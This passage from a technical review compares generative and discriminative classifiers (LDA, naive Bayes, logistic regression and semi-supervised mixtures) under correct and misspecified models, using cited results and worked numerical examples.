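| 1,000 | 37.9% | 21.9% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

Plain LDA does slightly better than logistic regression at 20 features and clearly worse at 100. Grandvalet and Bengio found the same pattern in experiments that also used unlabelled data. Shrinkage LDA, however, beats logistic regression in every row. Plain LDA does worst when there are as many features as examples, because some estimated variances are then almost zero and their inverses are very large. With more features than examples, it discards the directions in which the training data do not vary, and its error falls before rising again.

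These conditions favour shrinkage LDA, since the true covariance matrix is the one it shrinks towards. Shen and Dong also used a default penalty for logistic regression without tuning it. With 200 features and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring features, logistic regression had an error of 9.9% and shrinkage LDA 10.1%. On five real datasets, whose correct model is unknown, logistic regression did better on three and shrinkage LDA on two.

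Gu and Obuchi (2024), in *Analysis of High-dimensional Gaussian Labeled-unlabeled Mixture Model via Message-passing Algorithm*, come closer to the original problem because they combine labelled and unlabelled data. They assume a known covariance matrix with equal variances and no correlations, so only the class means have to be estimated. They calculate the performance of a mixture fitted by maximum likelihood with a tuned penalty on the squared size of the means, and compare it with an ideal method that also knows the distribution from which the means were drawn. Across a range of signal strengths, the largest relative gap in prediction error was about 0.007%, so a discriminative method could improve on the fitted mixture very little in this setting.

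Removing the penalty from logistic regression can reverse the ranking. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares plain LDA with unpenalised logistic regression on about 1,000 features. One feature predicts the label reliably, another agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the rest are noise. The LDA model is not exactly correct here, because the 90% feature takes only two values. When the first feature was very reliable, both methods had similar overall accuracy, but LDA did much better on examples where the 90% feature pointed to the wrong class. LDA gave that feature almost no weight even with only 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until there were thousands.

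When the main feature was four times as variable, LDA became worse than logistic regression on both measures. In the paper's map of results for 32 examples and 1,024 features, LDA tended to do better on both measures when the noise was strong, and logistic regression when it was weak.

Grandvalet and Bengio's results thus support a much narrower claim than "generally outperform". In their setting, a correct generative model with an unpenalised covariance matrix did worse than tuned logistic regression when data were scarce and better when unlabelled data were abundant. When the model is correct, they claim an advantage for the entropy penalty only on samples too small for the mixture to exploit its correct form fully. The abstract of their working paper, *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy* (2004), limits this advantage to cases where the number of features is of the order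 of the sample size. Their one experiment on real data, recognising facial expressions, included no generative classifier.

### Outliers and misleading clusters

The evidence against the mixture is stronger in two follow-up simulations, where its model is wrong. Grandvalet and Bengio first replaced 2% of each class with outliers that had the same mean but a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1 in every feature. They kept the class means from the 5% setting and again gave EM a favourable starting point, this time the parameters that best fit the fully labelled test data.

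The mixture now did worse than logistic regression at every sample size. Adding unlabelled examples reduced its error at first, then increased it once they greatly outnumbered the labelled ones. With all labels known and unlimited data, the outliers would roughly triple the estimated variance in every direction but leave the boundary in the right place. The unlabelled examples cause the harm, since a wrong model may fit them best with clusters that do not match the classes. The entropy penalty still helped logistic regression, whose error with 50 labelled examples fell from 8.5% to 6.6% as the number of unlabelled examples rose from 50 to 1,500.

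In the other follow-up, the inputs came from the original two clusters, but the labels were unrelated to the clusters. An example was positive if its second feature was larger than its first, so the true boundary cut through the middle of both clusters. The mixture's error rose steadily as unlabelled data were added, because these data gave increasingly good evidence about the clusters rather than the classes.

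The entropy penalty also relies on gaps between clusters, so its assumption was equally wrong here. However, cross-validation on the labelled examples set λ close to zero, and the method performed almost exactly like logistic regression on labelled data alone. The mixture had no comparable setting to reduce the influence of the unlabelled examples. Part of the discriminative method's robustness therefore came from its adjustable weight on the unlabelled data, and a generative model could also have such a weight.

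### When the wrong model beats the right one

When the covariance matrix is hard to estimate accurately, a classifier may do better by assuming a false one. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved that this can happen even when the Gaussian model behind LDA is exactly correct. They compared full LDA with an independence rule, a form of naive Bayes that uses the same estimated variances but sets every covariance to zero. This rule is misspecified when features are correlated.

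With a fixed number of features and unlimited data, LDA reaches the Bayes error, but the independence rule in general does not. Bickel and Levina instead let the number of features p grow faster than the number of examples n. The estimated covariance matrix then has no inverse, so they used the standard substitute, which inverts the matrix only in directions where the training data vary. LDA's worst-case error then tends to 50%, the same as random guessing.

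The proof uses a case with no correlations. The training examples span only a random set of about n of the p directions. If there are 100 times as many features as examples, those directions contain about 1% of the squared distance between the class means. LDA can therefore use at most about a tenth of the true distance between the classes, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as p/n grows.

The independence rule can tolerate far more features, since it is enough for the logarithm of p to be small relative to n. Its worst-case error then tends to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

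D √K / (1 + K)

K is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, maximised over the problems considered, and D is the smallest distance between the classes in those problems. Without correlations, K is 1 and the expression reduces to D/2, which gives the Bayes error. For D = 3, where the Bayes error is 6.7%, the worst-case error is 7.9% at K = 2, 13.2% at K = 5 and 19.4% at K = 10. Bickel and Levina estimated K at roughly 30 for a set of gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, on which naive Bayes did much better than LDA.

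Actual errors can be far below these worst cases, which occur only when the difference between the classes points in a particular direction relative to the correlations. In one of Shen and Dong's simulations, with 200 features and 1,000 examples, neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.8. K is then about 80, and the worst-case error for D = 3 is 37%. The error was 6.9% for naive Bayes, almost the Bayes error, 10.0% for plain LDA and 10.1% for logistic regression.

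The independence rule has limits too. If every pair of features has the same positive correlation, K grows without bound as features are added, and the worst-case error is again 50%. The theorem also requires that only a limited number of features contribute much to the class means, and its estimates of the means exploit this. Fan and Fan (2007) showed that the independence rule can otherwise be as bad as random guessing when it uses every feature, because small errors in thousands of estimated means add up. In Shen and Dong's table, the error of naive Bayes likewise rose from 7.7% with 20 features to 26.6% with 1,000, even though the features were independent and the Bayes error stayed the same.

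Bickel and Levina's result complicates any general preference for discriminative models. Full LDA and the independence rule are both generative, and the independence rule does better despite its wrong model because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

### A problem that separate class models cannot learn

Naive Bayes is often fitted by estimating each class's parameters only from that class's examples. Long, Servedio and Simon (2007), in *Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails*, asked whether this separation has a disadvantage that no choice of model can avoid. They define a generative learner as one that builds a "positiveness" score from the positive examples and a "negativeness" score from the negative ones, then gives each new input the label with the higher score.

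They constructed a family of problems with zero Bayes error. Each problem has two hidden strings of n bits, r and s. A third of the examples contain r and are positive, and another third contain s and are negative. Each remaining example specifies one of the n positions, and is positive if r and s have the same bit there and negative if they differ.

A learner trained on both classes together needs little data. Ten examples include both strings with probability over 96%, and comparing the strings then gives the label of every position.

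A separate learner never brings the two strings together. For a position missing from the training data, the positive score can depend on the bit in r but not on the bit in s, and the reverse holds for the negative score. Let P₀ and P₁ be the positive scores when the bit in r is 0 or 1, and let N₀ and N₁ be the corresponding negative scores. To label all four combinations correctly, the scores would have to satisfy

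P₀ > N₀ > P₁ > N₁ > P₀

This is impossible, so the learner mislabels at least one combination. When the strings are random, it therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of error on each position it has not seen. In any single problem, it could eventually see all n positions with their labels. But n can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of examples is enough for the whole family, whereas the discriminative learner needs the same small number for every n.

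Long and colleagues concede that the construction is "somewhat artificial and contrived". A 2006 version of the paper made a stronger claim, about computing time rather than the number of examples, but they withdrew it because its proof was flawed.

The theorem applies to any method that fits each class in isolation, but not to generative models in general. It does not cover LDA, because LDA pools both classes to estimate the covariance matrix. In Long and colleagues' problem, one could also fit the correct model of p(x,y) to all the data at once by maximum likelihood. Once both strings have appeared, only one member of the family gives the data nonzero probability, and applying Bayes' rule to it classifies every input correctly.

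## Where a wrong generative model ends up

If a generative model is correct, a poor implicit classifier improves with more data because the estimated parameters approach their true values. A misspecified model has no true parameter values, but its estimates usually still converge, and the quality of the classifier then depends on their limit.

### The closest member of the family

Let p(x,y) be the true distribution and q_θ(x,y) the member of the family with parameters θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average of log q_θ(x,y) over the training examples. By the law of large numbers, that average approaches its expected value under p, which is

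E[log q_θ(x,y)] = E[log p(x,y)] − KL(p ‖ q_θ)

Only the KL divergence on the right depends on θ, so maximising the left side means minimising the divergence. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore finds the member of the family closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the result this way and call the limit the KL projection of the truth onto the family. For the exact conditions, they refer to Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica* 50(1), 1982). One condition is that a single member is closest, because if two members tie, the estimate may keep moving between them.

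The projection matches some properties of the true distribution exactly. For instance, an exponential distribution fitted to positive data converges to one with the correct mean, whatever the true shape. Likewise, LDA converges to the true class means, class frequencies and pooled covariance matrix, and naive Bayes converges to the true frequency of each feature within each class. When naive Bayes is misspecified, its only error in the limit is that it treats the features as independent within each class.

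Being closest in KL divergence does not mean having the lowest error rate. The split of log p(x,y) into log p(y|x) + log p(x) carries over to the divergence:

KL(p(x,y) ‖ q_θ(x,y)) = E_x[KL(p(y|x) ‖ q_θ(y|x))] + KL(p(x) ‖ q_θ(x))

Only the first term on the right, the label part, affects the implicit classifier. If the label part and the input part had separate parameters, each could reach its own minimum, but in a generative model the same parameters usually appear in both.

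### A feature counted twice

Suppose two classes are equally frequent, feature A matches the label 70% of the time, and feature B matches it 80% of the time. A and B are independent within each class. The dataset includes A twice by mistake, perhaps as a temperature in two units. Naive Bayes treats the two copies as independent evidence.

The weight of a feature that matches the label with probability m is log [m/(1 − m)], which is 0.847 for each copy of A and 1.386 for B. The copies of A have a combined weight of 1.695, so naive Bayes follows A whenever A and B disagree. They disagree in 38% of cases, with B right in 24% of all cases and A in the other 14%. Both are wrong in a further 6%. Naive Bayes therefore errs 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the optimal rule, which follows B. More data make the estimated weights more precise but leave the error at 30%.

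Logistic regression reaches the optimum because it can give the copies weights that add up to 0.847. A naive Bayes model could also express this rule, but only if each copy matched the label just 60.4% of the time under the model, which would halve each copy's weight. The two parts of the divergence show why maximum likelihood does not select that model.

| Assumed match rate of each copy | Label part | Input part | Total divergence | Error rate |
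|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (maximum likelihood) | 0.049 | 0.562 | 0.611 | 30% |
| 60.4% | 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 20% |

At 60.4% the label probabilities are exactly right. But the model then assigns an even higher probability to the copies disagreeing than it does at 70%, although they never disagree. The input part therefore rises by 0.088, while the label part falls by only 0.049.

### A boundary in the wrong place

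LDA can fail more badly with a single feature. Suppose again that two classes are equally frequent, with every example of class 0 at 0, 90% of class 1 at 1, and the remaining 10% of class 1 at 21. (A little noise around each point would give the classes proper densities without changing the argument.) Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the classes perfectly.

The mean of class 1 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3. With equal class frequencies and a shared variance, LDA puts the boundary halfway between the class means, at 1.5, so it assigns the examples at 1 to class 0. These examples are 90% of class 1, which is half the data, so the error rate is 45%, only slightly better than the 50% from random guessing.

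The distant group lies on one side and pulls the mean toward it, unlike the symmetric outliers in Grandvalet and Bengio's simulation. Even if the group made up only 1% of class 1 and lay at 201, the mean would still be 3, and the error would rise to 49.5%.

Again, the family contains a much better classifier. A model with means at 0 and 1 has its boundary at 0.5 and makes no errors, while LDA has an error rate of 45%. With those means, the best variance is 20, compared with 18 for the maximum-likelihood solution that LDA uses, and the expected log-likelihood is lower by only ½ log(20/18), or 0.053 per example.

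The error-free model also has a slightly worse log loss on the labels, 0.66 against 0.62, because its variance is so large that it is barely confident about the examples at 0 and 1. The other model therefore does not simply fit the inputs at the labels' expense.

### When a wrong model does no harm

If the distant group lay at 10 instead of 21, the mean of class 1 would be 1.9 and the boundary would be 0.95. Although the Gaussian model would still be plainly wrong, it would classify every example correctly, because a model only has to rank the most probable class first to classify well.

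Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, made this argument for naive Bayes, whose independence assumption seldom holds. If the true probability of the positive class is 0.51 and naive Bayes puts it at 0.99, the estimate is far off but the decision is still optimal. They proved that naive Bayes makes the optimal decision for an input exactly when it scores the truly more probable class at least as high as the other.

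They also showed that this condition holds in half the volume of all possible combinations of true probability and model scores, whereas the model's probabilities are right only on a line through that volume. The figure of one half is less reassuring than it seems, because a rule that always made the opposite choice would be optimal in the other half.

Their analysis of a duplicated feature is more informative. Let s be the probability of the positive class given feature A alone, and t the probability given B alone, with equally frequent classes. The optimal rule predicts "positive" when t is above 1 − s. If A is entered twice, naive Bayes does so when t is above

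(1 − s)² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

The two thresholds coincide only when s is 0, ½ or 1, but they are never far apart. The decisions differ in about 10% of the square of possible values of s and t. That region includes the earlier example, where A points to the positive class and B to the negative one, so s is 0.7 and t is 0.2. Since t is below the optimal threshold of 0.3, the right answer is "negative", but naive Bayes answers "positive" because its threshold is 0.155.

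Some strongly dependent problems lie entirely outside such regions. In one such problem, an example is positive exactly when all its yes-or-no features are present, and every combination of features is equally frequent. Positive examples never lack a feature, so under naive Bayes one missing feature rules out the positive class. With two features, an example that has both gets a score of 1/4 for "positive" and 3/4 × (1/3)² = 1/12 for "negative". Naive Bayes thus gives this example a 75% probability of being positive when the true probability is 100%, but it classifies every example correctly.

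A small change to the rule can break this. If a positive example needs at least 8 of 25 features, naive Bayes also accepts examples with 6 or 7. The error rate is only 2.0%, but because just 2.2% of combinations are negative, naive Bayes misclassifies about nine in ten negatives. Its weights are fine here and only its threshold is wrong. Domingos and Pazzani added a constant to one class's score, chosen to maximise accuracy on the training data. In preliminary tests with up to 17 features, this gave perfect accuracy on all such problems. On a mushroom dataset, it raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

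They also compared naive Bayes with a decision tree, a rule learner and a method based on stored examples, on 28 datasets. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1%, against 76.2% to 77.6% for the others. The average dependence between pairs of features explained at most 4% of the variation in its advantage. On data about labour contracts, where dependence was strong, naive Bayes scored 91.3% and the decision tree 78.1%. On chess endgames, where dependence was very weak on average, naive Bayes scored 88.0% and the tree 99.2%. How badly the independence assumption fails is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy naive Bayes loses. However, the study did not include logistic regression, so it does not show how far naive Bayes was from the best linear rule.

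### Correct and misspecified models compared

*An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators* (Liang and Jordan, 2008) covers both situations in one theorem. It compares the two members of a generative-discriminative pair by their log loss on the labels in large samples. The models come from exponential families, which include naive Bayes over discrete features and the Gaussian model behind LDA.

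If the family is correctly specified, both fits converge to the truth and the generative one has the smaller estimation error, as Efron showed for Gaussian classes. In Liang and Jordan's smallest example, which has a binary input and a binary label with all four combinations equally frequent, the expected excess log loss is 0.75/n for the generative fit and 1/n for the discriminative one.

If the family is misspecified, the discriminative fit's limiting log loss on the labels is at least as low as the generative fit's, because it converges to the lowest such loss the family allows. Its loss also converges faster. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a parameter error of order 1/√n changes it only by order 1/n. The generative fit generally converges to a point where the gradient of the label loss is not zero, and there the same parameter error changes the loss by order 1/√n.

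On a slope, though, an error can lower the loss as easily as raise it. The slower rate mainly describes how much the result varies between training sets, and these variations cancel on average to leading order. The harm that more training data cannot remove is the distance between the two limits, which is 0.049 in the duplicated-feature example.

The theorem still allows a slightly misspecified generative model to do better in practice. Liang and Jordan would expect this at moderate sample sizes if the misspecification is very minor. The difference between the limits may be so small that the reduction in variance outweighs it until the dataset is enormous.

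Liang and Jordan tested the theory on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. The model had 45 tags and about two million features, and in it each word depended on its tag and each tag on the one before. Real language does not work like this, so to get data for which the model was correct, they generated artificial sentences from the fitted generative model.

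| Data | Training sentences | Generative accuracy | Discriminative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* text | 38,000 | 93.5% | 95.6% |
| Artificial sentences | 1,000 | 89.8% | 87.9% |

The ranking reverses, as predicted. But the artificial training set was also 38 times smaller, and a small sample favours the generative fit regardless, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of misspecification. The training accuracies on the real text are better evidence of that effect. The discriminative fit reached 97.7% on its training sentences, while the generative fit reached only 94.0%, barely above its test accuracy. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain most of the generative model's errors.

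### How unlabelled data make a wrong model worse

Unlabelled examples carry information about p(x) alone, so they shift the balance further towards the inputs. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, worked out the consequence from White's result. If a randomly chosen fraction r of the examples has labels, maximum likelihood converges to the θ that maximises

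r E[log q_θ(x,y)] + (1 − r) E[log q_θ(x)]

Splitting the first logarithm turns this into

r E[log q_θ(y|x)] + E[log q_θ(x)]

The fit to the labels is weighted by r, the fraction of examples that are labelled, relative to a constant weight of 1 for the fit to the inputs. If one example in ten is labelled, the fit to the inputs has ten times the weight of the fit to the labels.

In a correct model the same θ maximises both terms, so the limit does not depend on r and unlabelled examples only reduce the variance. In a wrong model the limit moves as r falls. If it moves to a worse classifier, adding enough unlabelled data will increase the error, however carefully the model is fitted. Cozman and colleagues stress this because some researchers had blamed such results on numerical problems in EM.

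A variation on the duplicated-feature example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose A matches the label only 60% of the time, while B still matches it 80% of the time. When naive Bayes is trained on labelled data alone, the two copies of A have a combined weight of 0.811, less than B's 1.386, so it always predicts the label B indicates. Its error rate is 20%, which is optimal even though the model is wrong.

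Without labels, the model is fitted to the inputs alone. The copies of A always agree, and a model with two clusters can reproduce this only if A is always present in one cluster and always absent in the other. With those clusters the model fits the inputs perfectly. A few labelled examples then determine which cluster is which class, and the resulting classifier predicts the class according to A and is wrong 40% of the time. If the model uses one match rate per feature for both classes, the fit switches to these clusters when about 37% of the examples are unlabelled. Adding more unlabelled data beyond that point does not correct them.

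Something similar can happen with real data. Cozman and colleagues trained naive Bayes on the Adult dataset of census records with 30, 300 or 3,000 labelled examples and growing numbers of unlabelled ones. Adding unlabelled examples reduced the error with 30 labelled examples but increased it with 300 or 3,000. With 30, the estimates vary so much that reducing their variance can outweigh the harm of converging to a worse limit, whereas with 3,000 there is little variance left to remove.

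One response is to improve the generative model. *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM* sorts news articles into those about a given topic and a negative class of all the rest, which can span up to 89 categories. A single naive Bayes component describes such a mixture badly, so the paper gives the negative class up to 40 components. With ten components, models with a higher likelihood also tended to classify more accurately (a correlation of 0.55), so fitting the unlabelled articles better helped the classifier.

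When the test results were used to pick the best number of components for each of ten topics, accuracy was higher on every topic than with plain naive Bayes on the labelled articles, for example 93.1% rather than 86.9% on company acquisitions. When cross-validation was used instead, accuracy rose on six topics and fell on four, with an average gain of half a percentage point.

### Changing what is maximised

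One can also keep the wrong model but train it only to predict labels from inputs. This conditional training sets the parameters θ to maximise Σ log q_θ(y|x) over the labelled examples, which for LDA and naive Bayes with yes-or-no features amounts to logistic regression. In the duplicated-feature problem, it would give the copies of A a match rate such as 60.4%. The parameters then no longer describe the inputs accurately, so the model is less useful for generating examples or recognising unusual ones.

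Between the two extremes lies a weighted objective, which Bouchard and Triggs proposed in *The Trade-Off Between Generative and Discriminative Classifiers* (2004). It gives the generative likelihood a weight α and the conditional likelihood a weight 1 − α:

α Σ log q_θ(x,y) + (1 − α) Σ log q_θ(y|x) = Σ log q_θ(y|x) + α Σ log q_θ(x)

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary generative training, and setting it to 0 gives conditional training. Dividing Cozman and colleagues' limit by r also gives the right-hand side, with α equal to 1/r. Adding unlabelled data to a generative fit is therefore like raising α above 1, whereas α should be lowered when the model is misspecified.

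A modest reduction in α can be enough. With a match rate of 70% for A and 80% for B, naive Bayes makes optimal decisions once α falls below about 0.74. The fit to the inputs no longer determines the decisions at that setting, but it can still reduce variance. The right α depends on how wrong the model is and how much data there are, neither of which is usually known, so one would choose it by cross-validation.

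*Discriminative Models, Not Discriminative Training* (Minka, 2005) interprets conditional training as ordinary maximum likelihood for a different model, one with fewer assumptions than the original. This model gives the inputs their own copy of the parameters, θ′, so the joint distribution is q_θ(y|x) q_θ′(x). Only the first factor depends on θ, so maximum likelihood chooses θ to maximize the conditional likelihood of the labels given the inputs.

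Lasserre, Bishop and Minka built on this in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models* (2006). They let the two sets of parameters differ but penalise the distance between them. Leaving out any other priors, the objective is

Σ_labelled log q_θ(y|x) + Σ_all log q_θ′(x) − ‖θ − θ′‖² / (2σ²)

If σ is close to zero, θ and θ′ must be nearly equal and the fit is generative. If σ is very large, the inputs have no influence on θ and the fit is discriminative. Unlabelled examples enter only the second sum, so σ also controls how strongly they can affect the classifier. Druck, Pal and colleagues applied two frameworks of this general kind to partly labelled data in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods*, balancing a discriminative likelihood of the labelled examples against a generative likelihood of all the examples.

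Zhang and Tan (2019), in *Semi-supervised Logistic Learning Based on Exponential Tilt Mixture Models*, instead drop the part of the generative model that Bayes' rule cancels anyway. They assume only that the ratio of the two class densities has the form used in logistic regression:

p(x|1) / p(x|0) = exp(b + wᵀx)

The density p(x|0) can have any shape. The unlabelled examples form a mixture of the two classes in an unknown proportion, which the method estimates along with b and w. Fitting this model is equivalent to predicting whether an example is a labelled negative, a labelled positive or unlabelled.

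When the assumed ratio is correct, the unlabelled examples cannot increase the large-sample variance of the estimates. But the gain is limited because, without a model of p(x|0), the shape of the clusters gives much less information about the boundary. Fixing the proportion of positives in the unlabelled data at its value in the labelled data reduces the method to logistic regression on the labelled examples alone. In Zhang and Tan's experiments, the method substantially outperformed existing methods when the two proportions differed.

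### Generative features with fitted weights

A more recent hybrid keeps the generative model of each feature and fits only the way the features combine. Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, call their version Smart Bayes. For each feature x_k they estimate the log-ratio of its densities in the two classes,

z_k = log [p(x_k|1) / p(x_k|0)]

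and use the z_k as inputs to a logistic regression:

log-odds = a₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_d z_d

Naive Bayes is the special case in which a₁ to a_d are all 1 and a₀ is the log-ratio of the class frequencies. With the duplicated feature, Smart Bayes can give each copy of A a weight of ½ and B a weight of 1, which yields the optimal rule. It also improves on ordinary logistic regression where a feature's effect is not linear, because z_k can be a curved function of x_k. Terner and colleagues estimate each z_k with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. They fit the splines by penalised logistic regression on that feature, so even this step does not require estimating a separate density for each class.

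In simulations with 32 features, Terner and colleagues drew both classes from Gaussian distributions or from heavier-tailed t-distributions, with means and covariances taken from a set of radar measurements. Smart Bayes had a lower error than logistic regression at every training size, and a lower error than naive Bayes when the training set was large. Naive Bayes could do better than Smart Bayes on small training sets, especially when the tails were light, because it has no weights to fit. Smart Bayes did better than both logistic regression and naive Bayes on several of the seven real datasets, six of which Ng and Jordan had used in 2001.

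Reweighting can correct for features that repeat one another, but it cannot restore information that the separate densities leave out. Suppose an example is positive when two yes-or-no features agree, and each feature is present half the time in both classes. Each feature then has the same distribution in both classes, so every z_k is zero and no choice of weights does better than guessing. Terner and colleagues note that one can get around this kind of limit by adding interaction terms to the regression or by estimating a joint density ratio for features known to be related.

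## Naive Bayes and logistic regression as the training set grows

A misspecified naive Bayes model can converge to a worse classifier than logistic regression, as it does with the duplicated feature, but it may get close to its limit with far fewer examples. Ng and Jordan argued that this difference often produces two regimes, with naive Bayes doing better on small training sets and logistic regression overtaking it on larger ones.

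Suppose that, as the training set grows, the error rate of logistic regression converges to the lowest that any linear rule can achieve. Naive Bayes with binary features also converges to a linear rule, so its limiting error cannot be lower than that of logistic regression. The same holds for Gaussian naive Bayes when both classes share each feature's variance, which makes it LDA with a diagonal covariance matrix.

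Next comes the speed of convergence. With n examples and d features, a linear rule chosen to minimise training errors has, with high probability, an error rate that exceeds the best linear rule's by at most an amount of order

√((d/n) log(n/d))

For any fixed tolerance, on the order of d examples are therefore enough. This follows from Vapnik's general theory, and in the worst case no method works with fewer.

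### Why log d examples can be enough

Naive Bayes estimates each parameter separately, so the accuracy of one estimate does not depend on how many other features there are. It estimates the frequency of a feature within a class as the proportion of that class's training examples that have the feature. With k examples of the class, the probability that this proportion differs from the true frequency by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²k).

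With two classes there are 2d proportions. The chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is 4d exp(−2ε²k). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

k = log(4d/δ) / (2ε²)

With 100 features, 450 examples per class are enough for all the estimated proportions to be within 0.1 of their true values with 95% probability. With 10,000 features, 680 examples per class are enough, and with a million features, 910 are enough.

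A classifier can be inaccurate even when each of its parameters is estimated accurately, because the log-odds are a sum of d terms and small errors can add up. If each term is off by at most τ, the sum is off by at most dτ, so the decision can differ from that of the limiting classifier only where the limiting log-odds are within dτ of zero. Ng and Jordan therefore bound how far naive Bayes's error exceeds its limit by the share of examples in that range, with τ of order √((log d)/n).

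The bound is useful only if few examples lie near the boundary. This is plausible when a fixed fraction of the features differ appreciably between the classes, because the expected log-odds then grow in proportion to d. Suppose 100 independent features each match the label 70% of the time. Each feature raises or lowers the log-odds of the true class by 0.847, and the total averages 34 with a standard deviation of 7.8. Even if estimation errors lowered every term by 0.1, the total would fall by only 10, and the decision would change for roughly one example in a thousand.

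These problems are easy, however. The optimal error rate in this example is about 0.002%, and it shrinks exponentially as more such features are added. If only a few of the features matter, the log-odds do not grow with d and the argument fails, which is consistent with Fan and Fan's negative result.

Points far from the boundary can also be misclassified. If the features are d copies of one feature that matches the label 70% of the time, the log-odds are always 0.847d or −0.847d. Naive Bayes then reaches its limiting error rate very quickly, but that rate is 30%.

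The two rates are also not strictly comparable, because the order-d rate for linear rules covers the worst possible distribution, while the log d rate assumes a favourable one. The theory therefore makes a crossing plausible but does not prove that logistic regression is slower on any given problem.

Naive Bayes learns quickly because of its independence assumption rather than because it is generative. Ng and Jordan point out that the covariance estimate in the full LDA model, which Efron analyzed, is singular until the number of examples is of order d, so full LDA cannot learn much faster than logistic regression.

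### Fifteen datasets

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones. At each training size they averaged the test error over 1,000 random splits. Naive Bayes usually did better on small training sets, and logistic regression caught up with or overtook it as the training set grew.

Logistic regression caught up with naive Bayes on nine of the 15 datasets. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, counted the exceptions as two of the eight continuous datasets and four of the seven discrete ones. Ng and Jordan attributed the exceptions mainly to datasets too small to show the large-sample behaviour.

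Ng and Jordan's comparison was uneven on small samples because they smoothed the frequencies in naive Bayes, which keeps its estimates away from 0 and 1, but put no penalty on the weights in logistic regression. When many boundaries separated the training data perfectly, they picked one at random. They acknowledged that penalties often improve logistic regression, but regarded them as a change of model. Some of the advantage of naive Bayes on small samples may therefore reflect the lack of a penalty in logistic regression. Grandvalet and Bengio's simulations had the reverse imbalance.

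### The lowest log loss can mean the most errors

The claim about limits assumes that training minimises the number of errors, but logistic regression minimises log loss. Ng and Jordan mention the difference, say they will largely ignore it, and formally analyse only the error-minimising version. That version is rarely practical because finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

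Maximizing likelihood can conflict with minimizing classification error. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time and two models, one that puts the probability of heads at 100% and another that puts it at 10%. The first model predicts almost every toss correctly, but a single tail makes its log loss infinite. Given enough tosses, maximum likelihood will therefore almost always select the second model, which predicts tails.

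The same conflict can ruin logistic regression. Take one feature and two equally frequent classes:

| x | Label | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | 5% |
| −1 | 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 0 | 5% |

The best linear rule predicts label 1 when x is positive. It errs only on the two distant groups, so its error rate is 10%. Logistic regression has a slope w and, because the problem is symmetric, an intercept of zero. Its expected log loss is

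0.9 log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(10w))

At w = 0 the derivative of this loss is −0.45 + 0.50 = 0.05. It is positive because the distant examples, though only a ninth as numerous as the others, each affect it ten times as much. Since the loss is convex, its minimum lies at a negative w, about −0.018. Logistic regression therefore predicts label 1 when x is negative and errs on 90% of examples, however large the training set.

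Reversing the sign of the slope would cut the error rate from 90% to 10% but raise the log loss only from its minimum of 0.6927 to 0.6945.

LDA fails in the same way. The distant examples pull the mean of class 1 to −0.1 and the mean of class 0 to +0.1. With a shared variance of 10.89, the slope is again about −0.018 and the error rate is 90%.

Here the two methods tie, so the discriminative limit is still no higher than the generative one. A second example breaks even that inequality. The classes are again equally frequent, and there are two yes-or-no features:

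| Features present | Share of class 1 | Share of class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 68% | 25% |
| Both | 27% | 25% |
| Neither | 5% | 25% |
| Second only | 0% | 25% |

The optimal rule predicts class 1 whenever the first feature is present, and its error rate is 27.5%. Naive Bayes converges to this rule although its independence assumption is false for class 1. When both features are present, it compares 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.257 for class 1 with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for class 0, and picks class 1. Logistic regression converges to

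log-odds = −1.925 + 2.991x₁ − 1.080x₂

With both features present, this comes to −0.014, so logistic regression picks class 0 and its error rate is 28.5%. Its log loss is still slightly lower than naive Bayes's, 0.5257 against 0.5259. This agrees with Liang and Jordan's theorem, which ranks the two limits by log loss, but ranking them by error rate needs further conditions.

### When minimising log loss is enough

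If the family of models is rich enough, minimising log loss does lead to the Bayes error. Zhang proved that, for any function used as the log-odds,

error rate − Bayes error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss)

The excess log loss is a classifier's log loss minus the lowest log loss that any function, linear or not, could reach. If the excess is 0.005, for instance, the error rate is at most 10 percentage points above the Bayes error.

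Logistic regression can reach the Bayes error even when the true log-odds are not linear, provided that its family of functions grows with the data, slowly enough to keep the estimation error small. Zhang proved a result of this kind for kernel methods, which fit linear rules to a very large set of transformed features.

The four-point example is consistent with the bound. In that example x determines the label, so the lowest possible log loss is zero and the excess log loss is 0.693. The bound is then 1.18, which is too large to rule out any error rate.

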